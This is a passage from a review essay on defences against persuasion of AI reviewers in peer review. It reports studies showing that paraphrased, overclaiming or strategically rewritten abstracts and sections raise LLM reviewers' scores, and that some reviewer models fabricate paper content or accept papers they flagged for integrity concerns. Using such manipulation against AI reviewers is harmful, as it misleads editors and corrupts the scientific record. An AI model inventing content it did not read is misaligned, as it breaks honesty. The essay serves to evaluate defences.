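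Statements about help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. The agent statement significantly lowered ratings from three of the six reviewers. Gemini 4 Argon took off 0.48 points on a ten-point scale when it gave only a rating, and 0.32 when it wrote a review first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took off 0.19 and 0.13 points, respectively. All six reviewers lowered their ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points, when the statement said that AI had done everything.

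Even if experiments run by an AI deserve more suspicion, Leysen and colleagues object to the penalty because the reviewers lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. They argue that doubt should lead to closer scrutiny of the work. That seems right, and an editor who has the statement can order this scrutiny without showing the statement to the reviewer.

Even a small penalty can get a good paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a venue where one AI reviewer accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers, and only one of the accepted papers discloses that an agent did much of the work. With the three reviewers that penalised this disclosure, the paper was rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more often than it would have been from a second review alone. They suggest that venues keep requiring the disclosure but consider not showing it to the reviewer. The study is preliminary.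 It tested one wording for each level of AI use, and its baseline was a statement that the authors had used no AI, not a paper with the disclosure section removed. Still, an editor risks little by removing the section, since it has no bearing on whether the results are right.

### What a new abstract does to the score

Authors use the abstract to summarise their evidence in the most favourable light. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford team tested how much the abstract matters by changing only that part of each manuscript, about 3.5% of the text in a typical conference paper.

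The sample of 100 papers consisted of 40 rejected ICLR submissions written by people, 40 rejected AI-written papers from Agents4Science (a conference for research by AI systems), and 20 published articles from *Nature Communications*. The researchers produced three kinds of new abstract: a paraphrase, a fresh abstract based on a summary of the paper, and one that overclaimed. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash served as reviewers, and each version of a paper got eight reviews.

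A rewrite counted as a success if it raised the average rating by a statistically significant amount. At least one of the three kinds of rewrite succeeded for about 38% of the 80 rejected conference papers. With three tests per paper, each with a 5% false-positive rate, chance alone could produce successes in at most about 15% of papers, so most of the effect is probably real.

When a rewrite succeeded, the rating rose by an average of 1.31 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 points for GPT 5.4 Mini on a ten-point scale. These averages exclude papers for which rewriting failed, so an author can expect a smaller gain. Rewrites succeeded most often on papers that the reviewer had clearly rejected at first, working for more than half of them, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers. An editor who uses a reviewer model to screen out weak submissions would therefore be relying on it for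 the papers on which it is most easily swayed.

The scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, although a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. Li, Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they rewrote whole papers. The new abstracts weren't more fluent by the usual measure, which is how predictable a text is to a language model. The fresh abstracts, which worked best, were slightly less predictable than the originals.

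The eight reviews of a paper also gave more consistent ratings after a paraphrase or a fresh abstract. An editor might take this consistency as a sign that the verdict is reliable, and more reviews from the same model would only strengthen that impression.

Keeping the reviewer's identity secret offers limited protection. When Li, Zhang and colleagues judged the rewritten abstracts with a different model or prompt, fewer rewrites succeeded, but the successful ones gained about as much. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, found the same with older models. Averaged over five conferences' rating scales, papers' scores rose from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.5 when the reviewer was the model the abstract had been optimised for, and to between 3.2 and 3.8 with a different reviewer.

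Kaneko's study is the larger of the two, with 640 manuscripts that the five conferences had not accepted. On the ICLR scale, paraphrasing the abstracts raised the average score from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on which model paraphrased them. Three annotators compared a sample of the paraphrased abstracts with the originals and rated their similarity in meaning at 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2, so the gains don't seem to come mainly from new claims.

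The effect was weaker in the journal articles, where the Oxford team tried only fresh abstracts. Ratings rose significantly for 20% of the articles with Gemini 3 Flash, by an average of 0.66 points, and for one article in 20 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The researchers note that these articles are about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract makes up about 1.5% of the text. But the articles were also published medical research rather than rejected submissions, and the study can't separate the effect of length from that of quality or field.

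These results suggest hiding the abstract, since two versions of a paper that differ only there would become identical, but neither study removed an abstract. Without one, a reviewer would probably get its first impression from the introduction, which tends to make the same claims at greater length, and authors would have a reason to polish that instead. The experiments also can't show how hiding the abstract would affect sound papers whose abstracts were accurate and helped the reviewer understand them.

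### What the reviewer loses

Some reviewer models may lose a great deal when the abstract is hidden, because they seem to base much of their judgment on it. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers gave a GPT-4o review system different amounts of one paper and asked whether it had a strong research background and addressed an important question. The answer was essentially the same whether the system had only the title and abstract, those plus the introduction, or the whole paper.

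When the system had only the title, it described a different paper from the same batch and still answered favourably. A reviewer model that lacks information may make something up instead of reporting that the information is missing, which is a risk for any defense that withholds text. But this is one example, and the question was about importance, which abstracts are meant to explain. The system also retrieved passages that matched each question, so it may never have used the whole paper.

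In a second test, Li, Hu and colleagues added exaggerated sentences to the abstract and conclusion of one paper. Its average score over five runs rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100. This only weakly supports the larger studies' findings, because the altered paper still scored 85 in two of its five runs, which was the original's lowest score.

Abstracts also contain information about quality. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, note that language models' scores seem to agree better with expert scores when the models read only titles and abstracts than when they read full texts. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) found the opposite when a model compared 100 papers in pairs. The rank correlation with human judgments was about 0.04 to 0.10 higher with the full text. Both comparisons kept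 the abstract and varied whether the model saw the rest of the paper, so neither measures how well a model would judge the body alone. Still, they suggest that removing the abstract could make a reviewer less accurate as well as harder to persuade.

Some of the information in an abstract is misleading, though. For 500 clinical medicine articles, Kousha and Thelwall found that sentence length in the abstract correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's scores (0.306) than with expert scores (0.150). Longer sentences don't make research better, so ChatGPT may be giving complex writing higher scores just because it is complex.

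An abstract mostly repeats what is elsewhere in the paper, but contribution lists and novelty claims may be the only place where the authors say what is new. A reviewer with web search can check a claim such as "we are the first to measure this directly" against earlier work. If the claim is removed, the reviewer may search for the wrong thing, or overlook the contribution and wrongly criticise the paper as unoriginal.

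There is some reason to accept that risk. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) analyzed about 99,000 articles from a UK national research assessment. About 17% of the abstracts contained at least one of 282 phrases that claim novelty. ChatGPT scored those articles 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on a four-point scale, depending on the broad subject, and in most fields the difference was larger for originality than for rigour or significance. But articles that claim novelty may really be more original, so the phrases may not have caused the higher scores.

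The discussion is the most harmful of these sections to withhold. Authors use it to state the study's limits and address other explanations, so a reviewer that can't see it may accuse them of ignoring a weakness they discussed at length. But language models also repeat the limitations that authors volunteer far more often than human reviewers do, according to work that Leysen and colleagues cite. Hiding the discussion would stop a reviewer from simply using those admissions against the authors.

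Text that seems irrelevant to the verdict can still affect it. *MMReview* (2025), a set of tests for automated reviewing, compared models' performance with and without a paper's reference list. Removing the list improved agreement with human preferences but made the soundness and presentation scores less accurate, perhaps because the paper looked incomplete. An editor who withholds an abstract should at least tell the reviewer, who may otherwise criticize the paper for lacking one.

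### Reviewing in two passes

The main objection to hiding a paper's claims is that a reviewer can't judge overclaiming without seeing them. A paper with a sound experiment and a false abstract would pass unchallenged. One answer is to withhold the claims until the reviewer has stated what the methods and results support. The reviewer then reads the abstract and compares it with that statement.

Suppose researchers test a reading app on 240 pupils aged 8 and 9. They randomly assign each pupil to spend 20 minutes a day either using the app or reading silently for ten weeks. Reading speed rises by 5 words a minute more in the app group (95% interval 2 to 8), and scores on a 40-point comprehension test rise by 0.4 points more (95% interval −0.6 to 1.4). They run no tests after the tenth week. In the abstract, they call this the first randomised trial of such an app and claim that the app makes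 primary-school children read faster and understand more, with lasting gains.

In the first pass, the reviewer gets the research question, methods and results, but no title, abstract, introduction or discussion. It writes that the trial supports one finding, a moderate gain in reading speed at ages 8 and 9 over ten weeks. It adds that the comprehension result is inconclusive, and that the trial can't show what happens at other ages or after the ten weeks. It gives a soundness score, and the editor keeps the statement and the score on file.

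In the second pass, the reviewer gets the abstract and checks each claim against that record.

| Claim in the abstract | What the first pass recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-school children read faster | Supported at ages 8 and 9 | Authors should state the ages |
| They understand more | Interval includes zero | Authors should withdraw the claim |
| The gains last | No test after week ten | Authors should withdraw the claim |
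| This is the first such trial | Nothing in the methods or results bears on it | Reviewer should search the literature |

The reviewer may change its soundness score only if it can point to a passage in the methods or results that it missed the first time. The unsupported claims go into a separate list, and the editor asks for a more accurate abstract. In a single pass, the reviewer might have been persuaded to accept the comprehension claim, or become suspicious and rejected a sound trial because of its abstract.

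The advantage of this design is that it doesn't depend on the model's ability to resist persuasion. If the authors had written a modest abstract, the input to the first pass would have been the same, so the first score could differ only through the model's random variation. Instructing the model to be strict can't guarantee this. But the guarantee covers only the text that the editor removes, and it no longer holds if the second pass can freely revise the score.

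The design could also produce false alarms. If the researchers had tested the pupils again after six months and put the results in an appendix, the first pass might miss them, and the second would then wrongly dismiss the claim that the gains last. The reviewer should therefore search the paper again for evidence before it calls any claim unsupported.

Hiding too much creates another kind of false alarm. If the study's only aim had been to find out whether pupils would keep using the app for ten weeks, a reviewer who didn't know that might criticise the small gain in reading speed. Giving the reviewer the research question should prevent this, as long as the wording doesn't hint at the answer.

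*Do Methods Support the Claims?* (Ballakuraya, 2026) describes a system that works somewhat like the second pass. A language model extracts novelty claims from a paper's introduction, finds the relevant passages in the methods and judges whether they support each claim. Its comments resembled those of the paper's own human reviewers more than those of reviewers of other papers. But the model reads each claim first, so the authors' wording guides its search for evidence. The study also did not test whether a bolder wording of the same claim would change the judgment.

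The search found no test of hiding the abstract and none of the full two-pass design. A convincing test of the two-pass design would count how often the second pass objected to a claim that the paper supported.

### Neutral rewriting

Instead of hiding the abstract, an editor could have a separate model rewrite it, or the whole paper, in a plain tone before the reviewer reads it. The reviewer would still know what the authors claim.

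The second probe by Wang and colleagues gives an idea of the possible downside of hiding the abstract and claims. They reworded the key claims of the same 100 papers to be cautious, neutral or bold, and compared the scores with those of the originals.

| Wording | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Neutral wording made no significant difference to scores, which suggests that an ordinary paper would lose little from neutral rewriting. Cautious wording lowered scores much more. A rewriting model that added a few too many hedges could therefore lower the scores of sound papers without changing their results.

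Bold wording lowered scores slightly but significantly for both models, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues found that assertive claims of novelty raised them. The two teams used different models and rewrote different things, so authors can't count on confident wording to raise their scores. Both teams found that cautious wording lowered scores.

The probe can't show whether neutral rewriting works as a defense, because the originals were ordinary conference papers that nobody had optimised for a reviewer model. Kaneko provides more relevant evidence, reporting that paraphrasing a submission before review partly undoes the effect of an optimised abstract. That makes sense if the gain depends on particular wording, but a gain from what the abstract emphasises could survive a paraphrase.

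Rewriting can also lose information. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared scores based on the original abstracts with scores based on model-written summaries. The correlation with human scores was 0.333 for the abstracts and 0.193 for the summaries. A summary drops more than a careful rewrite would, but the result is a reason to be cautious about replacing the authors' text with a model's version.

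A neutral tone also doesn't make a claim true. A faithful rewrite of the reading-app abstract would still include the claim that comprehension improved. To correct that claim, the rewriting model would have to review the paper, and the authors' framing could then persuade it as easily as it could persuade the reviewer. Neutral rewriting therefore can't replace the comparison in the second pass.

### Framing that stays in the body

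Hiding or rewriting the abstract still leaves many other parts of the paper that can persuade the reviewer. Even the title can affect the score. Li, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same abstract received different scores under different titles.

The best evidence comes from *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers revised the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion of more than 500 unpublished machine-learning papers, and could also rephrase the methods and the analysis of the results. They left the figures, tables, equations and reported numbers unchanged. Across three reviewer models, the average score rose by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

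Yang and colleagues found that changing the related work and the discussion raised scores far more than polishing the prose did. Highlighting strengths reliably helped, while attempts to explain away weaknesses often backfired. Hiding only the abstract would leave in place the sections where some of the most effective changes were made.

The first pass described above would also remove most of these sections, along with the related work, which a reviewer needs to judge whether a result is new. Someone would have to supply that background from outside the paper, and an outside summary can bias the reviewer too. In Wang and colleagues' study, summaries of related work that portrayed the field as flourishing raised Gemini 2.5's scores by 0.16 points, and summaries that portrayed it as stagnant lowered GPT 5.1's scores by 0.31. A list of earlier studies and their findings, without comment on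 the state of the field, would probably be safer.

The authors' descriptions of their methods and results have to stay, because the reviewer can't judge the study without them. An editor can try to reduce their influence by having the reviewer read the tables before the text that interprets them, although no study found so far tests whether the order matters.

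## Does requiring evidence for each criticism help?

This defense requires the reviewer model to tie each criticism to something a third party can look up, such as a passage, a table, a calculation or a cited source. An editor can't remove the authors' descriptions of their methods and results, but can use this requirement to make the reviewer check them. A reviewer that compares claims with results should depend less on how the authors describe those results, and the editor can discard criticisms that turn out to be wrong.

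Studies so far have mostly measured accuracy. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet et al., 2026) found that a system built to verify its criticisms caught about as many planted errors as a single model with a short prompt, and that far fewer of its criticisms were false. Neither this audit nor the other studies below tested whether requiring evidence makes a verdict harder to sway with wording.

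### From a claim to a score

The procedure has four steps, illustrated here with the invented reading-app trial from the previous section. First, the reviewer extracts a claim, such as that pupils who used the app understood more. Second, it finds the relevant result, in this case the comprehension scores. Third, it records a conflict, because the difference between the groups was inconclusive. Fourth, it scores the paper from the recorded findings alone, so the comprehension claim does not raise the score, however confidently the authors state it.

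The last step matters most for resisting persuasion. If the reviewer can still rate the paper on a general impression, the record won't keep persuasion from affecting the rating. Some of the reviewer models that Jiang and colleagues tested flagged concerns about a paper's integrity and accepted it anyway.

A criticism with a quotation can still be wrong. The quoted words may not appear in the source, they may be irrelevant to the criticism, or the criticism may be false even if the quotation is accurate and relevant. The table shows four criticisms of the reading-app trial.

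| Criticism | Evidence the reviewer gives | Exists | Relevant | Criticism true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty pupils dropped out | A sentence that is not in the paper | No | – | No |
| The authors did not randomise the pupils | The sentence giving the pupils' ages | Yes | No | No |
| Pupils who used the app understood less than the others | The comprehension result | Yes | Yes | No |
| The trial does not establish a gain in comprehension | The comprehension result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

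Software can catch the first of these criticisms by searching the paper for the quoted words. Catching the next two requires judging what the passage means, and most systems use another language model for that.

### Reviewers that keep a record

In *ProReviewer* (2026), Fang, Feng and Gurevych built a reviewer around a log of its findings. The model starts with only the paper's title and table of contents. At each step, it opens a section or looks up a table or equation, then logs what it learned. The log holds claims, questions and notes. A claim starts as "to be verified" and can become supported, weak or invalid, while a question can be open, partially answered or resolved. For example, if the introduction includes a claim of robustness across domains but the experiments cover only one, the model records the gap.

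The model drafts its review from the log and must cite log entries for every strength and weakness. The software rejects any point that cites nothing or cites an entry that doesn't exist. During training, the model earned a reward for giving an overall score close to the human average. The citation rule doesn't cover that score, so a general impression can still influence it.

Linking each review point to a note in the model's log doesn't ensure that the point is accurate. In an audit of the finished reviews, the cited notes supported 98.3% of the review points, but only 87.2% of the cited notes were faithful to the manuscript. An editor who checked the review only against the log would miss the notes that misrepresented the paper.

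The log seems to improve the reviews. Fang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ICLR 2025 papers and tested it on 1,000 from ICLR 2026. Three language models graded each review on four qualities, such as technical depth and grounding in the paper. These grades, averaged with a measure of how close the review's score was to the human one, came to 0.57 out of 1. In the comparison that comes closest to isolating the log's effect, a system with the same base model, training stages and rewards but no log got 0.49.

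However, these grades mostly measure how a review reads. ProReviewer scored 0.40 on verifiability (how well a review justifies its criticisms), while a much larger model that splits the review into a tree of questions scored 0.51. In a separate test on papers with planted logical errors, ProReviewer identified only 27% of the errors, though the best competing system identified 21%.

ProReviewer reads only the manuscript. *EGTR-Review* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also searches the literature. The system splits the paper into fragments, retrieves up to three relevant records for each, and gives each fragment one of five labels, which determines what the reviewer does next.

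| Evidence label | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence, supports | Checks that the evidence really backs the paper's claim |
| Strong evidence, refutes | Identifies the conflict |
| Weak evidence, such as a title or abstract alone | Asks for clarification and avoids a firm judgment |
| No evidence found | Examines the paper's own methods, experiments and reasoning |
| Not verifiable, such as writing quality | Applies general reviewing criteria |

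The rules in the middle rows should protect sound papers. The reviewer doesn't treat a lack of support in earlier work as a fault, since new findings often have none. When it has seen only an abstract, it asks a question instead of alleging a flaw.

The final filter is looser. It keeps any comment that can be traced to a place in the paper, a piece of outside evidence or a step in the model's own reasoning. A comment that rests only on the model's reasoning can therefore pass without evidence that a third party could check.

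Qiu and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate the full system and tested it on 329 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2024. Its reviews resembled the human reviews slightly more than the best competing system's did, scoring 23.6 on word overlap against about 22.8. The full system scored 26.8. Language-model judges and human experts also preferred the smaller model's reviews to those of competing systems. But a review that resembles a human review can also repeat its mistakes, so the overlap scores only weakly support the claim that requiring evidence makes criticisms more accurate.

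### How well can models check a criticism?

Both systems rely on a language model to decide whether a passage supports a claim. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability on real reviews. The researchers split reviews of NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024 papers into single claims and selected 800. Five models judged whether the manuscript supported each claim, partly supported it, did not support it or could not settle it. Two people with training in computer science labelled 300 of the claims by hand.

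Even when given the whole manuscript, no model agreed with the human labels on more than 38% of those 300 claims. Always answering "partially supported" would have matched the labels on 36%.

The models may be better than this suggests. The 300 claims came from a set whose original labels reflect how authors replied to the criticism, and the human labels are distributed in much the same way. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also had two models label all 800 claims using only the manuscript, with a person settling disagreements. These labels matched the original ones for only 22% of the claims. A model that read the manuscript correctly could therefore disagree with a label based on what the authors conceded. But even on the claims where the labels matched, the best accuracy with the whole manuscript was only 54%.

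In a simpler test, the researchers avoided uncertain labels by taking 500 statements from the papers themselves, so the right answer was always "supported". The models judged the statements from retrieved passages. They accepted between 74% and 90%, depending on the model and the search method, and wrongly rejected the rest.

The researchers inspected 150 of these errors. In 55%, the model had found the right passage but rejected the statement because the passage didn't repeat a small detail, such as an exact count. In another 36%, the search hadn't found the supporting passage. In the remaining 9%, the software couldn't read the answer. An editor who demands near-verbatim support for each criticism would therefore reject many correct ones.

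The five models were small or are now at least a generation old, so current models may do better. The study still gives a reason not to treat one model's judgment of another's criticism as final.

### An audit with clean papers

Zubeldia and colleagues provide the best evidence on false alarms, because their reviewers also read papers without planted errors. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three copies with four errors each: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one in the general text. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total.

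The study tested twelve reviewer systems, eleven of them in both fields. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the papers under two prompts, one a single sentence and the other detailed. Claude Code, a version of Claude that can read files and run programs, used the same two prompts. The study also included three publicly available reviewers.

The twelfth system, SKEPTHICAL, is the researchers' own and comes close to the full procedure of extraction, checking and recording. To check numbers, two models from different companies extract statements from the paper, each with a quotation of at least eight words. The system keeps a statement only if both models found it. A third model then reads the quoted passage without being told the number. If it finds the same number, a program does the arithmetic. These steps test separately whether the quotation exists, whether it contains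 the extracted number and whether that number is wrong. Another model looks for errors that this process misses, and the system marks those findings as not mechanically verified.

To check citations, SKEPTHICAL selects important factual statements that rely on other papers, downloads those papers and asks a model whether they support the statements. It tells the model to use only the downloaded paper. It also checks equations with computer algebra and uses several models to look for general problems. A typical 12-page paper takes about 24 minutes.

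The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each of the leading systems detected. The short prompt is 471 words long and lists the four kinds of error to look for. The researchers tested it separately from the twelve main systems. The last column shows what percentage of each system's criticisms of clean papers were clearly false.

| Field and system | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | False criticisms |
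|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Astrophysics** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 28.9 | 88.9 | 90.5 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 3.4 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 3.5 |
| SKEPTHICAL | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 2.8 |
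| **Machine learning** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 28.9 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 63.9 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 42.2 | 95.6 | 91.1 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 57.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 81.1 | 13.0 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 60.0 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 6.8 |
| SKEPTHICAL | 53.3 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 84.4 | 76.7 | 4.0 |

The choice of model mattered more than anything else. With the one-sentence prompt, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 50 percentage points in both fields. Two smaller models that other teams had trained specifically for reviewing detected fewer than 3% of the errors.

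A reviewer that can verify a claim may not do so unless the system requires it. The clearest case is citation errors in astrophysics, where SKEPTHICAL detected 46.7% of the errors and none of the other eleven systems detected more than 26.7%. Claude Code had access to the same online archive but never retrieved a cited paper. In the same runs, it wrote programs to check numbers and mathematics when given the detailed instructions, but wrote none when given the one-sentence prompt.

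In machine learning, enforced retrieval brought no advantage. SKEPTHICAL detected 53.3% of the citation errors, while three systems without enforced retrieval detected between 57.8% and 60.0%, a difference that could be chance. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models already know much of the machine-learning literature. More of the machine-learning errors, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, could also be spotted with general knowledge of the field (14 of 45, against 4 of 45 in astrophysics). If this explains the result, retrieval would help most in fields the models know less well.

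The most informative comparison for false alarms is between SKEPTHICAL and GPT-5.5 with the short prompt. Their overall detection rates were within two percentage points of each other in both fields, but 17.1% of GPT-5.5's criticisms of the clean astrophysics papers were false, compared with 2.8% of SKEPTHICAL's. In machine learning, the figures were 21.4% and 4.0%. SKEPTHICAL made seven clearly false criticisms across the 30 clean papers.

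In astrophysics, detailed instructions achieved much of this without any verification, reducing GPT-5.5's share of false criticisms to 3.4%. With the same instructions, the share in machine learning was 13.0%. An editor therefore can't count on a longer prompt to have the same effect in every field.

Unlike the false-alarm rates defined earlier, these percentages are the fraction of a reviewer's criticisms that are false, so they also depend on how many correct criticisms it makes. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 made 12 false criticisms out of 131 with the one-sentence prompt and 9 out of 69 with the detailed instructions. The percentage rose even though authors would have faced fewer false criticisms.

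SKEPTHICAL's low figures may also make it look somewhat better than it is. Criticisms of mathematics were the least reliable and made up half of all false criticisms. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The researchers used SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics checker to decide which were false, so a mistake by that checker could mark another system's correct criticism as false or a wrong one from SKEPTHICAL as correct.

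Language models also judged the general criticisms, but they often disagreed with one another, and no person checked their judgments. The detection figures are more reliable. On one paper, a researcher who didn't know the models' verdicts agreed with 127 of the 132. In the other five cases, the models had credited a detection that the researcher rejected.

### When the problem is something missing

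Each error planted in this audit was at a specific place in the text. Zubeldia and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't cover missing controls or inadequate experiments. These are among the most important problems a reviewer looks for, and requiring evidence works worst for them because a reviewer can't quote a control that the paper lacks.

Suppose that in the reading-app trial the people who gave the comprehension test knew which pupils had used the app. If the authors disclose this, the reviewer can quote the sentence and object. If they don't, the reviewer can still fairly complain that the paper doesn't rule out biased testing, but has no passage to cite. A strict rule that every criticism must quote the paper would exclude this complaint, so authors who disclosed a weakness would do worse than authors who left it out.

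Peerify counts a reviewer's claim as supported only if the manuscript provides clear evidence for it. A complaint that something is missing can therefore easily be labeled "not determined", because the relevant evidence is absent. A checker that reads only a few retrieved passages also can't rule out that the missing material appears elsewhere in the paper.

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a better rule, which requires different evidence for different verdicts. To refute a criticism, the checker has to quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper, and software confirms the quote. To uphold a complaint that something is missing, the checker has to list at least three terms it searched for without finding the item. If the paper addresses the point badly or incompletely, the verdict is "partial" and the criticism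 isn't refuted. If the checker can't tell, it has to report that.

The researchers used this rule to check human reviewers' criticisms of 101 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021. Of 5,527 criticisms that the papers could in principle settle, the checker upheld 34.1%, refuted 18.2%, and reached no clear verdict on nearly half.

The editor's handling of the unclear half therefore matters as much as the rule. About a third of criticisms survive if each one needs proof, and more than four fifths survive if each one stands until someone refutes it. The first policy favours authors, and the second exposes them to many unproven objections. An editor could avoid both problems by sending the unclear criticisms to the authors as questions and leaving those criticisms out of the score until someone settles them.

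The 18.2% may overstate how often reviewers were wrong. The checker read the final published papers, not the versions the reviewers saw. About 89% of all the refuted criticisms assumed that something was missing, and authors may have added it in response to the review.

To test the checker, Liu and colleagues took 25 sentences from one paper and turned each into a complaint that the paper omitted that point. The checker should refute the complaint for that paper and uphold it for an unrelated one. It got 48 of 50 verdicts right. The test was easy because each point was either stated outright or entirely absent. Real disputes often concern a control that the authors ran under another name or only in part.

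The rule is also limited because the checker can uphold only complaints that something is missing. If a reviewer correctly points out a wrong table entry or a false step in a proof, the checker can't confirm the error by searching, so its verdict is "partial" or "unclear". SKEPTHICAL's calculations can confirm some of these errors, and the two approaches could be combined by requiring the kind of evidence that suits each criticism.

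| Criticism | Evidence the reviewer should record |
|---|---|
| Two parts of the paper conflict | Both passages |
| A number or equation is wrong | The passage and a calculation that anyone can repeat |
| The paper misrepresents a source | The authors' sentence and the passage in the source |
| Something is missing | The terms and sections searched, and why the study needs the item |
| The work is unimportant or unoriginal | The comparison with earlier work, labelled as a judgment |

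A reviewer that reports a missing item should also explain which conclusion is in doubt without it, because a failed search doesn't show that the item matters. Otherwise, the reviewer could search for a dozen standard experiments, find none of them and fill its review with true but trivial complaints. For the reading-app trial, the explanation might be that testers who expected the app to work could have marked its users more generously.

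A reviewer also has to think of what might be missing before it can search for it. Liu and colleagues built checklists from past reviews partly to help with this. Given a list of 100 questions, a language model found 30 of 32 verified human criticisms about missing material. But a model that answered every question with a complaint would have found all 32, so this test can't measure how many sound papers would face false complaints.

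### Accuracy is not resistance to persuasion

None of these studies gave a reviewer two versions of one paper, with the same content but different wording, and compared the scores. The tests with planted errors and the audit of ProReviewer's notes measure accuracy, while the comparisons with human reviews measure how closely the reviewer's output resembles them. A reviewer could do well on all of these and still give a higher score to the more assertively written version of a paper.

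The closest evidence concerns overclaiming. Zubeldia and colleagues planted blatant general errors in papers, including an abstract that contradicted the results and a sweeping generalisation that the experiments didn't support. On average, the capable systems detected 69% of these errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, which suggests that reviewers often notice an obvious overclaim. But the planted sentences changed the paper's content, and the test didn't measure whether an unnoticed overclaim raised the paper's score.

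Requiring evidence for each criticism may offer some protection against persuasion, because two versions of a paper with the same tables should lead to the same findings if the reviewer checks the same things. But the paper's emphasis may influence what the model checks, and confident wording could make a flaw seem minor when the model rates how serious it is.

An evidence requirement could even make a reviewer penalize bold writing instead of rewarding it. A bold version of a paper makes larger claims, so the reviewer will find more conflicts between claims and results. If each conflict lowers the score, a sound study with a bold abstract will score below the same study with a cautious one. Listing unsupported claims separately from flaws in the study, as in the two-pass review described earlier, would reduce this risk.

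The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run because Li, Wang and colleagues already have 120 papers rewritten in opposite rhetorical directions. Researchers could have the same reviewer model score both versions of each paper, with and without an evidence requirement, and see whether the requirement narrows the score gap between versions. They would also need papers known to be sound, so they could count the false criticisms under each condition.

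### Praise and withdrawn criticisms

Persuasion mainly works by getting a reviewer to give credit that the evidence doesn't justify. Requiring evidence only for criticisms doesn't prevent this, because the reviewer can still praise without evidence. Most discussion of evidence focuses on criticism because a false criticism harms an author.

Requiring evidence for each criticism can also raise scores on its own. Suppose a reviewer starts at 5, adds a point for each strength and subtracts one for each weakness. It lists three of each, for a score of 5, but one strength and one weakness have no evidence. If the editor deletes only the unsupported weakness, the score rises to 6, although nobody has learned anything new about the paper. Deleting the unsupported strength too returns the score to 5.

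ProReviewer avoids this imbalance by requiring log entries for strengths as well as weaknesses. But the kind of evidence matters more for praise than for criticism, because authors supply plenty of favourable sentences to quote. A reviewer could support "the method is robust" by quoting the same claim from the abstract. The quotation exists and is relevant, but it only repeats the claim. Evidence for a strength should therefore come from the design, the data or a calculation, not the authors' assessment of their own work.

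A reviewer can also be persuaded to drop a criticism. It may note a problem in the methods, then read a confident discussion and leave the problem out of the final review. If the reviewer keeps no record, the editor can't tell whether it found an answer to the problem or was swayed by the paper's confidence. ProReviewer's log keeps a history of changes to each entry, so the editor can see the reversal, but a change of status doesn't by itself explain why the reviewer dropped the criticism.

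Liu and colleagues' rule for refuting a criticism could serve as a standard for withdrawing one. Before withdrawing an objection, the reviewer would have to quote the passage that answers it, and a second check would confirm that the passage does so. A reviewer that had objected to the comprehension claim could withdraw the objection if it found a second comprehension test with a clear result, but not just because the authors call the gain "meaningful". The same standard could apply to pressure from an author's reply.

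Human decision-makers don't reliably separate correct criticisms from incorrect ones either. At NeurIPS 2021, senior reviewers known as area chairs wrote a note explaining each decision. Liu and colleagues found that about 5% of the issues raised by a single reviewer appeared in the note, whether their checker had upheld the issue, found it partly right or refuted it. Issues raised by several reviewers were much more likely to appear, but again their correctness made no clear difference. A record of why each criticism was upheld or refuted would give an area chair a better basis for judging it than the number of reviewers who made it.

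## Can disagreement within a panel of models reveal a persuaded reviewer?

With a panel of several models, or several runs of one model, an editor can compare verdicts instead of relying on one. If persuasive writing sways one member but not the others, their verdicts will differ and the editor can find out why.

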